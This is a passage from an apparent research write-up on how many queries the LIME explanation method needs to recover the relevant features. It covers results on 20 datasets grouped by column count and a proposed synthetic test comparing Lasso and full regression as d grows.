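The results on real datasets are only suggestive. Grouping the 20 datasets from 2021 by number of columns gives the following averages for LIME with standardized columns.

| Columns | Datasets | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 10 to 18 | 9 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 24 to 58 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

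LIME did best on the smallest datasets, but for logistic regression it did worse on the middle group than on the largest. The datasets also differ in their categorical columns, correlations and number of columns that matter, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of d.

A proper test would take little computation, because the model needs no training. A researcher could write a function that adds k chosen weights and a few interactions of known size, then hide those k features among d − k irrelevant ones. The test would find the smallest number of queries at which LIME lists exactly the right k features in half of its runs. For k = 10, the Lasso threshold rises from about 101 queries at d = 100 to 195 at d = 10,000. A regression on all the features, which the LIME library uses instead of forward selection for lists longer than six, needs more than 10,000 queries at d = 10,000. If the theory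 carries over, the number of queries LIME needs at large d should jump when a user asks for seven features instead of six.
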